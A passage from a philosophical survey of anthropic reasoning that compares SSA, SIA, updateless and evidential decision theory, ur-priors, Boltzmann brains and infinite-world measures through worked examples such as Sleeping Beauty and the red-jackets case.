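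He adds that double counting also affects SSA, using a version of Sleeping Beauty from Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius. Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, but if it lands heads she hears a bell on Tuesday. Before she listens for the bell, she gives each of the four possible awakenings a probability of 1/4. When she hears no bell, her credence in heads falls to 1/3, even if she uses SSA over these awakenings. If she is an evidential reasoner who can bet only when there is no bell, she counts two bets if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads, so she bets as if heads had a probability of 1/5.

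Carlsmith reports the complaint that someone who believes SIA but always acts on an updateless policy is like a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy, an analogy supplied by Carl Shulman. He replies that people, including those who don't share his views on decision theory, will still want to know whether the Doomsday argument is sound or whether the universe is infinite. This is a good reason to keep asking these questions, but in giving it he concedes that the answers may never affect the choices of a consistently updateless agent.

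In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, which is not about anthropics, DiGiovanni (2026) objects more broadly to arguing from choices to beliefs. He imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because it seems obvious that he should, and who then assigns a high probability to winning because that would make playing sensible. Someone who decides that Beauty should pay 67p for a coupon, and then picks the credence that yields that price, is reasoning in the same order. According to DiGiovanni, "I should do this" is only a claim that there are good reasons to do it, so it can't be one of those reasons.

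DiGiovanni suggests that this undermines most Dutch book arguments, which seems too strong. The fact that a set of bets loses money however the coin lands is a reason to refuse the set, not just an intuition about what to do. He gives the certainty of better consequences as an example of a good reason. But it is a reason for someone choosing the whole set, and a person who wakes without having committed in advance is choosing only one bet.

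### Ten people and some red jackets

An evidential reasoner who refuses to update can also end up with a bad plan. The proof that she will not want to abandon the best plan assumes that the people who share her evidence are exactly the people who choose as she does, and that she cares about their winnings as much as her own. The first assumption fails in Conitzer's rooms, where people with different evidence choose alike. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes another case where it can fail, because people with the same evidence may choose differently.

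You close your eyes and enter a room with nine other people. God picks one of the ten at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only the chosen person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket may take a bet that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. You see that you have a red jacket, but you can't see the others.

With the minimal reference class, your credence in heads stays at 1/2, since somebody was going to find themselves in a red jacket either way. If you count only your own bet, it is worth ½(1 + C) − ½ = C/2, and you accept for any positive C. Before the toss, however, you had only a 1/20 chance of getting a red jacket on heads and a 1/2 chance of getting one on tails. A plan of accepting was therefore worth

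(1 + C)/20 − 1/2 = (C − 9)/20,

which is negative whenever C is below 9. Someone who updates lowers her credence in heads to 1/11 and accepts only if C is above 9, which is the right answer.

You might count only your own bet because you are selfish, or because you doubt that the others will choose as you do. To see how much the second reason matters, suppose you care about everyone equally, and let r be how much more likely each of the others is to accept if you accept. The table shows how large C has to be before you take the bet.

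| Link between choices | EDT without updating | EDT with updating | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| r = 1/2 | 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| r = 1 | 9 | 99 | 9 |

Not updating gives the right threshold only if the others are certain to choose as you do, and updating gives it only if their choices are independent of yours. For EDT to get every row right, your odds on tails would have to be 10/(1 + 9r) to 1, which is 10 to 1 when r is 0 and 1 to 1 when r is 1. These odds would shift whenever you changed your mind about how similarly other people make decisions, so it is hard to regard them as a measure of how likely the coin is to have landed tails.

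One weakness of the example is that DiGiovanni stipulates that the ten people go through the same deliberation, which makes it odd for them to choose differently. He suggests that unconscious factors might separate them, and claims only that such cases are plausible. The selfish version does not need their choices to differ. Ten selfish people whose choices match perfectly will all accept at C = 5 if they do not update, though each would have wanted a plan of refusing.

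### Copies as a way to win the lottery

Updating also has some alarming consequences for an evidential reasoner who can make copies of herself. Lukas Finnveden supposes that she cares only about how much money goes to a certain charity. She can donate $10 now, or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also cheaply create 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. Suppose she resolves to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to create 1,000 copies who have exactly her present evidence. Given this resolution, SIA sets her credence in winning at

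(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

The ticket now seems to be worth $91 to the charity, so she buys it, though by an ordinary calculation it is worth $1. She expects to win because she has resolved to make copies if she does, much as Adam expected a deer because he had resolved to have children if none came. In a comment on *EDT with updating double counts*, Finnveden adds that a similar scheme works against evidential reasoners who use SSA, and credits Vivek Hebbar with finding it.

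Finnveden concluded in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (2026) that an evidential reasoner should keep her prior unchanged and use her observations only to determine which copies she is choosing for. One reply instead blamed evidential decision theory (EDT), because it recommends acts for being good news. A theory that evaluated buying the ticket by its effects would not recommend the scheme, whether or not the agent had updated. DiGiovanni had already compared schemes of this kind to familiar objections to EDT that involve no copies. The comparison may be fair, but it does little to help someone who wants to keep EDT.

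Finnveden thinks that proofs cause the same trouble as observations. Suppose you consider two mathematical claims independent and each 50% likely. You try to prove the first, an equal number of your copies try to prove the second, and everybody who tries to prove a true claim succeeds. You find your proof, so you are now 50% confident that both claims are true. If both are, two groups of successful provers will bet that both are true, and if only the first is, just your own group will. If you reason evidentially and expect the other group to bet as you do, you will therefore risk up to $2 to win $1. Before anyone started, the expected value of risking the full $2 was ¼ × $2 − ½ × $2 = −$0.50 for each pair of provers, one from each group. Conitzer's rooms example has the same structure, with colors in place of proofs.

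If she mustn't learn from proofs either, it is unclear where her prior could come from. A real person doesn't already have a complete and consistent set of probabilities. She has to work them out by reasoning, which the argument seems to forbid. Finnveden regards this as an open problem and says it has made him less happy with EDT.

Two of the replies try to solve it. According to the first, agents whose choices are linked must already share whatever beliefs they need to use EDT at all, so nobody could count those beliefs twice. Finnveden doubts that all such agents would start from the same beliefs. The second reply is that your bet is also evidence about how similar agents bet on countless other questions. If you account for all of them, you will bet as you would have under your prior, even though you have updated. Finnveden objects that this works only because most decisions are a tiny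 part of a very large universe. You could still end up counting twice if a decision had high enough stakes everywhere.

### Which prior to keep

In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Wei Dai objected that an agent who expects her future self to update in ways she would now regret has a reason to make herself updateless. Most agents in the long run may descend from agents who did this, so hardly any of them will update anthropically. Dai found it strange that so few agents would use a correct way of reasoning.

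DiGiovanni answered that those agents will not update, because their predecessors bound them not to, and that nobody has bound him. This seems right, since the fact that many people are keeping a promise is no reason for you to keep it if you never made it.

Dai then raises a harder case, in which you resolve that if you ever become convinced you should be updateless, you will use today's prior rather than the one you have by then. You might later realize that you would have made the same resolution at 15 if you had known about the issue, and decide to use the prior you had then instead. Dai sees nothing to prevent this. A machine with a fixed decision theory could use that theory to determine which prior to use, but humans are still revising the ideas they act on.

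DiGiovanni would use the prior he has when he makes the change. An earlier self might have preferred a different prior, but he does not think it is a mistake, from his present point of view, not to follow it. Another commenter asked whether Dai would want his ten-year-old self to have that much power over him.

DiGiovanni's answer is consistent, but it implies that what Beauty will pay for a bet depends on when she becomes updateless. If she becomes updateless on Sunday, she will pay up to 67p for a coupon on tails. If she wakes up, updates by SIA and becomes updateless a minute later, her fixed prior for tails is 2/3, and she will pay up to 80p. Her evidence, her goals and the coupon are the same in both cases.

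### Learning which odds to use

An updateless agent never revises her prior, but with suitable values she can bet as if she were learning from experience whether SSA or SIA is correct. Suppose that in each round of a game, every player has a 1/11 chance of becoming 100 copies and a 10/11 chance of staying as she is. Before each round, she chooses between two coupons. One pays $1 to each resulting copy if copying happens, and the other pays her $1 if it does not. Everyone keeps their memories and plays again. Under SSA, the odds are ten to one against copying. SIA multiplies the weight of copying by 100, which makes the odds ten to one in favour.

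If her values weight each possible future self by the average of the probabilities that SSA and SIA assign to being that person, the two halves balance in the first round and she is indifferent between the coupons. Eight rounds later, one of her successors remembers five copyings and three rounds without any. That history is 100 times as probable under SIA as under SSA, so nearly all the weight on this successor's own future comes from the SIA half. Under the best policy, as judged at the start, this successor therefore bets on copying, while one who remembers only three copyings bets against it.

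The agent has followed one policy throughout, which is what an ordinary reasoner would do if a hidden coin toss had decided at the start whether the game used SSA's odds or SIA's.

However, someone first had to build the equal mixture of SSA and SIA into her values. With other values, she would appear to learn something else. If she valued her copies' money only after certain sequences of copyings, her bets could even look like those of someone who breaks the rules of probability.

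An onlooker also couldn't learn from the game which rule is true. On average, one of every eleven original players becomes 100 copies in the first round, and the other ten stay single. Afterwards, 100 of the 110 people have evidence for SIA, while ten of the eleven original players have evidence for SSA. To decide which group is the better guide, the onlooker would already have to know whether to count people or original players.

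### What each theory has to start from

A causal reasoner needs a credence for every point at which she might now be choosing, and in some problems it isn't obvious what those points are. Cooper and colleagues describe twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with memory loss in between, and her side counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

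F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea before each choice, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. If Dorothea is a thirder and takes this model seriously, she has credence 1/7 that she is the real one. With those beliefs, CDT can endorse the plan that is best in advance.

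This approach goes so far in fitting beliefs to a decision theory that a different formula for F could change Dorothea's credence about who she is, even if everything she sees and remembers stayed the same. One defence is that anything certain to act exactly as you do should count as a copy of you, but this doesn't cover Theodora, who only tends to act as Dorothea does. The method also fails in some cases where the other party's behaviour jumps suddenly as p changes, because no reasonable self-locating beliefs will make CDT agree with the best plan.

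An evidential reasoner doesn't need simulations, because she can treat her own choice as evidence about Theodora's. She needs to know how strong that evidence is, which is r in the jackets case. She also needs probabilities for the worlds, and has to decide whether her observations should change them.

An updateless agent needs values that determine how much each copy of her counts, and a date at which to fix her prior. She can then choose without any credence about which copy she is. But Carlsmith suspects that anthropic questions may arise again when she fixes the prior. She already knows then that she exists, so she must first decide whether her existence is evidence about what the world is like.

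## What a principled anthropic prior would require

To avoid that decision, an agent needs a prior that doesn't take her own existence for granted. The usual candidate is an ur-prior, a probability distribution over every centre in every possible world that she would hold before having any evidence. Nobody has ever been in that position, so an ur-prior instead represents how strongly each body of evidence supports each conclusion. The hope is that a good one would settle every anthropic question at once.

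### How an ur-prior works

The probability of a world is the sum of the probabilities of its centres. To find your credence in anything, you condition the ur-prior on everything you know now. Your earlier beliefs don't affect the result, as Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues point out in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*. The professor with the noon meeting can come to believe that noon has arrived because he ignores his 11:30 credences and conditions the ur-prior on what the clock shows now.

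If the ur-prior covered only occupied centres, "I exist" would be certain from the start and could not be evidence for anything. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell 2021) therefore adds a null centre to each world, representing the possibility that the world is actual and you are nobody in it. In Sleeping Beauty, one can assign 1/4 to each of the three possible awakenings and 1/4 to a null centre in the heads world, so that heads and tails each start at 1/2. Being awake rules out the null centre, which lowers the probability of heads to 1/3.

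In general, SIA gives each occupied centre 1/N of its world's probability, where N is the largest number of occupied centres in any world, and gives the null centre the rest. SSA divides a world's whole probability equally among its occupied centres, and the null centre gets probability only if the world is empty.

The null centre is partly a choice about how to write down the prior. Dogramaci and colleagues show that a prior without null centres gives the same answers as SIA if it weights worlds by population from the start. But that prior gives heads a probability of 1/3 before anybody has any evidence, even though the coin is fair.

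### Two questions and three rules

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* derives the rival rules from two questions. How likely was I to exist in this world? If I did exist, how likely was I to be this particular observer? Suppose that world w contains N(w) observers, n(w) of whom have exactly your evidence. Then

P(I have this evidence | w) = P(I exist | w) × P(I am one of those n(w) observers | I exist, w).

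| Chance that I exist in w | Who I would be | Probability of my evidence in w | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N(w) | Each observer equally likely | Proportional to n(w) | SIA |
| 1 if anyone exists | Each observer equally likely | n(w)/N(w) | SSA, wide class |
| 1 if anyone exists | Certainly someone with my evidence, if there is one | 1 if n(w) is at least 1, otherwise 0 | SSA, minimal class |

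The minimal class is based on the idea that I was bound to be whoever I am. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this, but thinks it at least as plausible that "I" refers to a first-person perspective that could equally have been any observer's. Of the two remaining rules, he slightly prefers SSA on this approach.

The minimal class has a problem because no single ur-prior can contain its answers. In a world where one person sees red and another sees blue, if I was certain to see red because somebody does, and certain to see blue for the same reason, the two probabilities would add up to 2. Dogramaci and colleagues prove more generally that no ur-prior can give every centre some probability while treating "I exist" as no more informative than "somebody exists" and "I see red" as no more informative than "somebody sees red".

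One can save the minimal class by giving each kind of experience in a world an equal share of probability and assigning the rest to the null centre. But then my chance of existing in a world rises with the variety of its experiences, which is a strange answer to the first question. The repair also fails if there are three shades where neighbouring shades look alike but the two extremes do not.

We can't settle either question by investigation, because, as Burock objects, nobody knows of a selection process behind our existence that we could check.

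### Five requirements

The literature contains at least five requirements for a principled anthropic prior, each with a case that tests it.

- It should match known chances. If the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday and that they will toss a fair coin tonight, her credence in heads should be 1/2.
- It should satisfy Reflection, so that you can't foresee your credence moving in a particular direction. The test is Conitzer's example of the two coins, one for each day.
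- It should not depend on an arbitrary reference class. The test is whether chimpanzees outside the Incubator affect what the people inside should think about the coin.
- It should not lead to scepticism, even if most of the minds with your evidence are deluded.
- It should make sense in infinite worlds, where rival theories may all imply infinitely many people like you.

Dogramaci and colleagues divide the first requirement in two. The ur-prior should give equal probability to worlds that differ only in how a fair coin lands, and it should still do so conditional on the toss being in the future. They prove that if an ur-prior meets both conditions and gives every centre some probability, it must treat "I exist" as stronger evidence than "somebody exists", and must also distinguish "I have this evidence" from "somebody has it". To prove the first part of this result, they use the Sleeping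 Beauty case and reasoning close to Elga's.

A three-day example establishes the second. Somebody sees green on Monday, and a fair coin is tossed that night. If it lands heads, somebody sees green on Tuesday and red on Wednesday. If it lands tails, somebody sees red on both days. With the minimal class, seeing green leaves the credence in heads at 1/2, because somebody sees green either way. The 1/2 for heads is divided between Monday and Tuesday, while the 1/2 for tails all goes to Monday. If the division is equal, the credence in heads given that it is Monday is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3, even though the coin hasn't been tossed yet.

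SSA fails in Sleeping Beauty and the minimal reference class fails here, while SIA gives the right chance in both. This is a better argument for SIA than any of the betting arguments, because it doesn't depend on a decision theory.

### Minds made by chance

All three rules give equal probability to centres in the same world that have the same evidence. Dogramaci and colleagues discuss a stronger principle, centre indifference, under which any two centres in a world have equal ur-prior probability even if their experiences differ.

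Indifference has alarming consequences if the universe lasts long enough for matter to form brains by accident. These Boltzmann brains, the extreme case of Bostrom's freak observers, last only a moment, but some of them have exactly your experiences and apparent memories. Suppose our best cosmology implies that a finite number of minds have your evidence, and that among them are a trillion Boltzmann brains for every ordinary person. Indifference then implies that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. But if you are, you have never read about any astronomical observations, so your apparent evidence for the cosmology is worthless.

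Dogramaci and colleagues, following a recent argument by Elga, say that you can't believe both that the cosmology is probably right and that you are probably an ordinary person. In their view, you can either trust your senses and reject the cosmology, although ordinary scientific methods support it, or conclude that you are massively deluded in some way, not necessarily as a Boltzmann brain.

Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, calculates how strongly your evidence can favor a universe hospitable to life over one that contains only Boltzmann brains. Suppose B brains have your evidence in each universe, and H ordinary people also have it in the hospitable one. Under SIA, your evidence then multiplies the odds of the hospitable universe by (H + B)/B. The evidence is decisive if ordinary people greatly outnumber the brains, but makes almost no difference if the brains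 greatly outnumber the people. With the minimal reference class, the factor is always 1, so seeming to live in an orderly world is no evidence that you do.

If SSA's reference class is wide enough to include brains with chaotic experiences, your orderly experience is strong evidence that the universe will end before many such brains can form. Gunter considers this at least as presumptuous as anything SIA implies.

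### Favouring minds that are not deceived

Dogramaci and colleagues examine a remedy they call centre bias, which gives deceived centres less probability than undeceived ones in the same world. Some familiar replies to scepticism seem to support it. One is that you may trust your senses because you could not inquire into anything otherwise. If so, you have a reason to believe that you are not deceived, but not that deception is rare. Someone who accepts indifference must believe that deception is rare to justify believing that she is not deceived. If engineers were about to start keeping large numbers of deluded brains in vats, she would have to expect the project to fail.

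A two-day case shows the trouble with bias. On Monday, one person sees a green room and then dies. That night, somebody tosses a fair coin. On Tuesday, a new person wakes to one of two rooms. If the coin landed tails, the room is green. If it landed heads, the room is white but lit green, and the person takes it to be green. Suppose the prior gives a deceived centre a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one.

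| | Heads, Monday | Heads, Tuesday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day case | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sleeping Beauty | 1 | no centre | 1 | 1 |

The two Monday weights are equal because the coin has not yet been tossed, and the two tails weights are equal because neither person is deceived. The probability of heads is therefore 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35, although the coin is fair. Sleeping Beauty has no discounted centre, so heads gets 1/3. The bias has recreated Beauty's problem in a story that has two people and no memory loss whichever way the coin lands.

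One could use the biased version of SSA, which gives heads a prior probability of 1/2 and divides it between the two heads centres in the ratio 10 to 1. A person who learns that it is Monday should then be 20/31, or about 65%, confident that the coin will land heads tonight.

The biased version of SIA assigns probability 9/40 to a null centre in the heads world, 10/40 and 1/40 to the other heads centres, and 10/40 to each tails centre. Heads now has probability 1/2 both at the start and given that it is Monday, and the figure of 0.35 applies only to someone who sees green and doesn't know the day. However, your chance of existing is 11/20 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, even though two people exist either way. Dmitri Gallow suggested that a coin toss that doesn't affect who exists, or for how long, should not affect how likely you are to exist. Dogramaci and colleagues prove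 that no biased prior can respect both this principle and future chances.

A discount factor of 0.1 is also far too large to solve the Boltzmann brain problem. If there were a trillion Boltzmann brains for each ordinary person, you would still almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain unless the factor were much smaller than one in a trillion. With a factor that small, the probability of heads in the two-day case is almost exactly 1/3.

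It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. Suppose you press a button that you know will shine red light on a white wall. If the resulting experience counts as deceptive, a prior biased against deception will make you more confident that the wall is red. Defining deception as having rational credences that are badly wrong would be circular, because the ur-prior is supposed to determine which credences are rational.

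Bias can violate Reflection too. Your eyes are closed, and you know that you will see a red wall when you open them. You think there is a 1% chance that trick lighting will be the cause. With a discount of 0.1, opening your eyes lowers your credence in trick lighting to about 0.1%, although you see exactly what you expected, so you could open them just to feel safer.

One can avoid this by discounting a person's whole life if they are ever deceived. But suppose that Harry and Sally have the same evidence, and a fair coin will decide whether both die or both live. If they live, Harry will hallucinate. This discounts his present moment only in the world where they live, so each of them should be 2/3.1, or about 65%, confident of dying.

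### Weighting by the length of a program

Another approach, which combines the universal distribution with absolute self-sampling, favours centres that are easy to locate. Wei Dai proposed it on the Everything list in the late 1990s and later rejected it, and Hal Finney and Paul Christiano developed it further.

The universal distribution gives each output the probability that a chosen general-purpose computer prints it when fed random bits as a program. A program of L bits has probability 2^(−L), so short programs dominate. Supporters assume that the shortest program that prints your experiences has two parts, one that simulates a world and one that locates you in it. Absolute self-sampling then treats your present moment as a draw from all possible moments, weighted by this distribution. A moment gets a high weight if its world has simple laws and a short description is enough to locate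 it there.

Suppose that identical people live in numbered rooms. Room 1's address takes 1 bit, the addresses of rooms 2 and 3 take 3 bits each, those of rooms 4 to 7 take 5 bits each, and so on. The weights are 1/2 for room 1, 1/8 each for the next two rooms and 1/32 each for the next four. With infinitely many rooms, they add up to 1. SIA would make you certain that there were infinitely many rooms rather than a million. With these weights, the infinite world gets only about a millionth more weight than the finite one. Boltzmann brains may also get little weight, if an accidental brain in an immense void has a much longer address than a person on a planet.

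But the weights are hard to believe when there are only two rooms. They imply that each occupant should be 4/5 confident of being in room 1, and so should pay up to 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if the holder is in room 1. At that price, the two occupants would together spend £1.60 to win £1. Both are equally real and have the same experiences, so it is hard to see why the length of a room number should matter.

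Nobody knows what the shortest programs are, and no general method can find them. If the shortest way to locate you were "choose an observer at random", the approach would behave like SSA. A different computer could give the short address to room 2, so the problem of choosing a reference class becomes the problem of choosing a computer.

### Keeping location apart from physics

*The Noonday Argument* proposes a method that begins by dividing theories into detailed hypotheses about who observes what, instead of putting worlds and locations into a single distribution. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain one ball or ten numbered balls, and a hundred people at a conference each draw a ball and put it back. You draw ball 1. Somebody was almost certain to draw ball 1 on either theory. But if there are ten balls, there are 10^100 possible lists of who drew what, and the person with your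 name drew ball 1 in only a tenth of them. Counting lists therefore lowers the probability of the ten-ball theory from 1/2 to 1/11, without assuming that you are a random observer.

The same counting weakens the case for solipsism. "Only one person exists" covers a separate hypothesis for each person who might be the only one. If there are a hundred billion candidates, being you is as surprising under solipsism as it is under SSA in a world where all of them exist.

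Names don't help people who are unsure which person or moment they are, so the full method, weighted fine-graining, adds a second step. For each place you might be, you work out how well each detailed hypothesis would do if you were sure you were there. You then average these results, weighting each by how likely you are to be in that place. If you learn more about your location, you change the weights and recalculate.

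Beauty's credence in heads is then 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. The method also avoids the mistake that other double halfers make with Conitzer's two coins. When Beauty sees heads, the world where both coins landed heads gets a weight of 1, because she would see heads on either day. Each of the two mixed worlds gets a weight of 1/2, because she would see heads on only one of the two days. The probability that the coins match therefore stays at 1/2.

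The main objection, as *The Noonday Argument* admits, is that this isn't ordinary conditioning. A hypothesis that has lost credence can regain it when the weights change, so the method gives up the main attraction of an ur-prior, that one distribution fixes every later credence. As in Bostrom's hybrid view, Beauty's credence in heads also moves towards 1/3 if the experiment is repeated many times, which might happen in a large enough universe.

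### Evidence for many universes

Isaacs and colleagues look for a conclusion that the rival rules share. Life seems to require physical constants within a narrow range. Ian Hacking and Roger White argued that our universe having suitable constants is not evidence that there are many universes. The existence of other universes doesn't make this one more likely to suit life, just as rolling other dice doesn't make this die more likely to land on six.

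Under an ur-prior, SIA and SSA can both favour a theory with more universes, but to different degrees. Suppose that each universe independently has a 1/10 chance of suiting life and contains one observer if it does, and that all observers have the same evidence. The expected number of observers is 0.1 with one universe and 1 with ten, so SIA favours ten universes by 10 to 1. The probability that anyone exists is 0.1 with one universe and 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, with ten. SSA therefore favours ten universes by about 6.5 to 1, and using the minimal reference class gives the same ratio.

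Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems showing that, in an idealised setting, any updating rule that meets a few reasonable conditions will count fine-tuned life as evidence for many universes. Hacking and White in effect judge how likely you were to exist by considering this universe alone, whereas the rules in the calculation allow for the possibility that you existed in another one. Anyone who still finds the dice comparison convincing has to reject one of the conditions. The result constrains an ur-prior but does not single one out, since it does not rule out SIA, SSA or the minimal class.

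### Infinite worlds

Many current theories imply an infinite universe, a case Dogramaci and colleagues set aside as too difficult. Gunter generalises Bostrom's Observation Equation by letting each observer-moment have any weight, so it covers strong SIA as well as SSSA. In an infinite world, the equation's sums may be infinite, or the weights may all be zero.

Gunter suggests replacing the number of observers with their density, defined as the number of observers inside a ball around any point divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball grows. If this limit exists, it doesn't depend on the starting point, provided that there is a bound on how densely observers are packed. Under this version of SIA, the Presumptuous Philosopher could no longer prefer a theory just because it implies a larger universe, but she would still prefer one in which observers are packed a trillion times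 more densely.

Some worlds have no limiting density. Gunter describes a universe of rings, alternately full and empty, each with as much area as everything inside it. The density swings forever between values near 1/3 and 2/3, like the proportion of days in Bostrom's example of *a* and *b*.

Comparing universes also requires a common unit of volume. If everything in one universe were half the size, its density would be higher for no good reason. Gunter proposes measuring a region by how much information it can hold. This works for universes made of discrete cells, but in a continuous universe even the exact position of one particle can take infinitely many digits to state.

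Gunter also tries to show that SIA need not make us certain that the universe is infinite. Surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, allow a prior that leaves finite universes a substantial probability even after each universe is weighted by its number of observers, as SIA requires. But Gunter finds this prior by choosing the desired final probabilities and dividing by the number of observers. This shows that SIA is consistent with doubt that the universe is infinite, but gives no independent reason to adopt the prior.

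### Which conflicts are proved

| Candidate | Known chances | Reflection | Reference class | Scepticism | Infinite worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong SIA | Matches them | Fails in Sleeping Beauty | Not needed | Boltzmann brains are a threat | Needs densities or a special prior |
| SSSA, wide class | Fails in Sleeping Beauty | Fails if the class includes Sunday | Needed | Boltzmann brains are a threat | Proportions may not exist |
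| SSSA, minimal class | Fails in the three-day case | Fails with two coins | Fixed by one's evidence | An orderly world is no evidence of order | Observations lose their force |
| SIA with bias | Matches them | Fails on opening one's eyes | Needs a definition of "deceived" | Safe with a steep enough discount | No fixed discount is steep enough |
| Universal distribution | Depends on unknown programs | Depends on unknown programs | Needs a choice of computer | Possibly safe | Gives definite weights |
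| Weighted fine-graining | Matches them in Sleeping Beauty | Holds in Sleeping Beauty and with two coins | Starts from all possible locations | Avoids solipsism | Assumes finitely many locations |

Some of these conflicts can be proved, at least when there are finitely many worlds and centres and every centre has nonzero probability. No ur-prior that matches chances in both senses can agree with SSA or the minimal class. Matching chances also conflicts with Reflection for anyone who updates by conditioning, because Beauty then can't assign heads probability 1/2 both on waking and on learning that it is Monday. Weighted fine-graining avoids this conflict only because it departs from conditioning.

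Other entries count as failures only if one shares an intuition. Nobody has proved that Reflection should bind a person who knows that a drug will erase her memory, or that a prior held before all evidence must agree with a coin's chance. If the prior need not agree, SSA can give a thirder's answers by starting with more weight on populous worlds. The case for bias also assumes that we are not Boltzmann brains. Causal thirders and evidential double halvers both agree with the best advance plan, so that agreement doesn't decide between the priors.

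The failures of Reflection are more serious with bias than with indifference, though. Dogramaci and colleagues note that indifference leads to them only when somebody loses real memories or acquires false ones. Bias leads to them even when a person with a perfect memory opens her eyes and sees what she expected.
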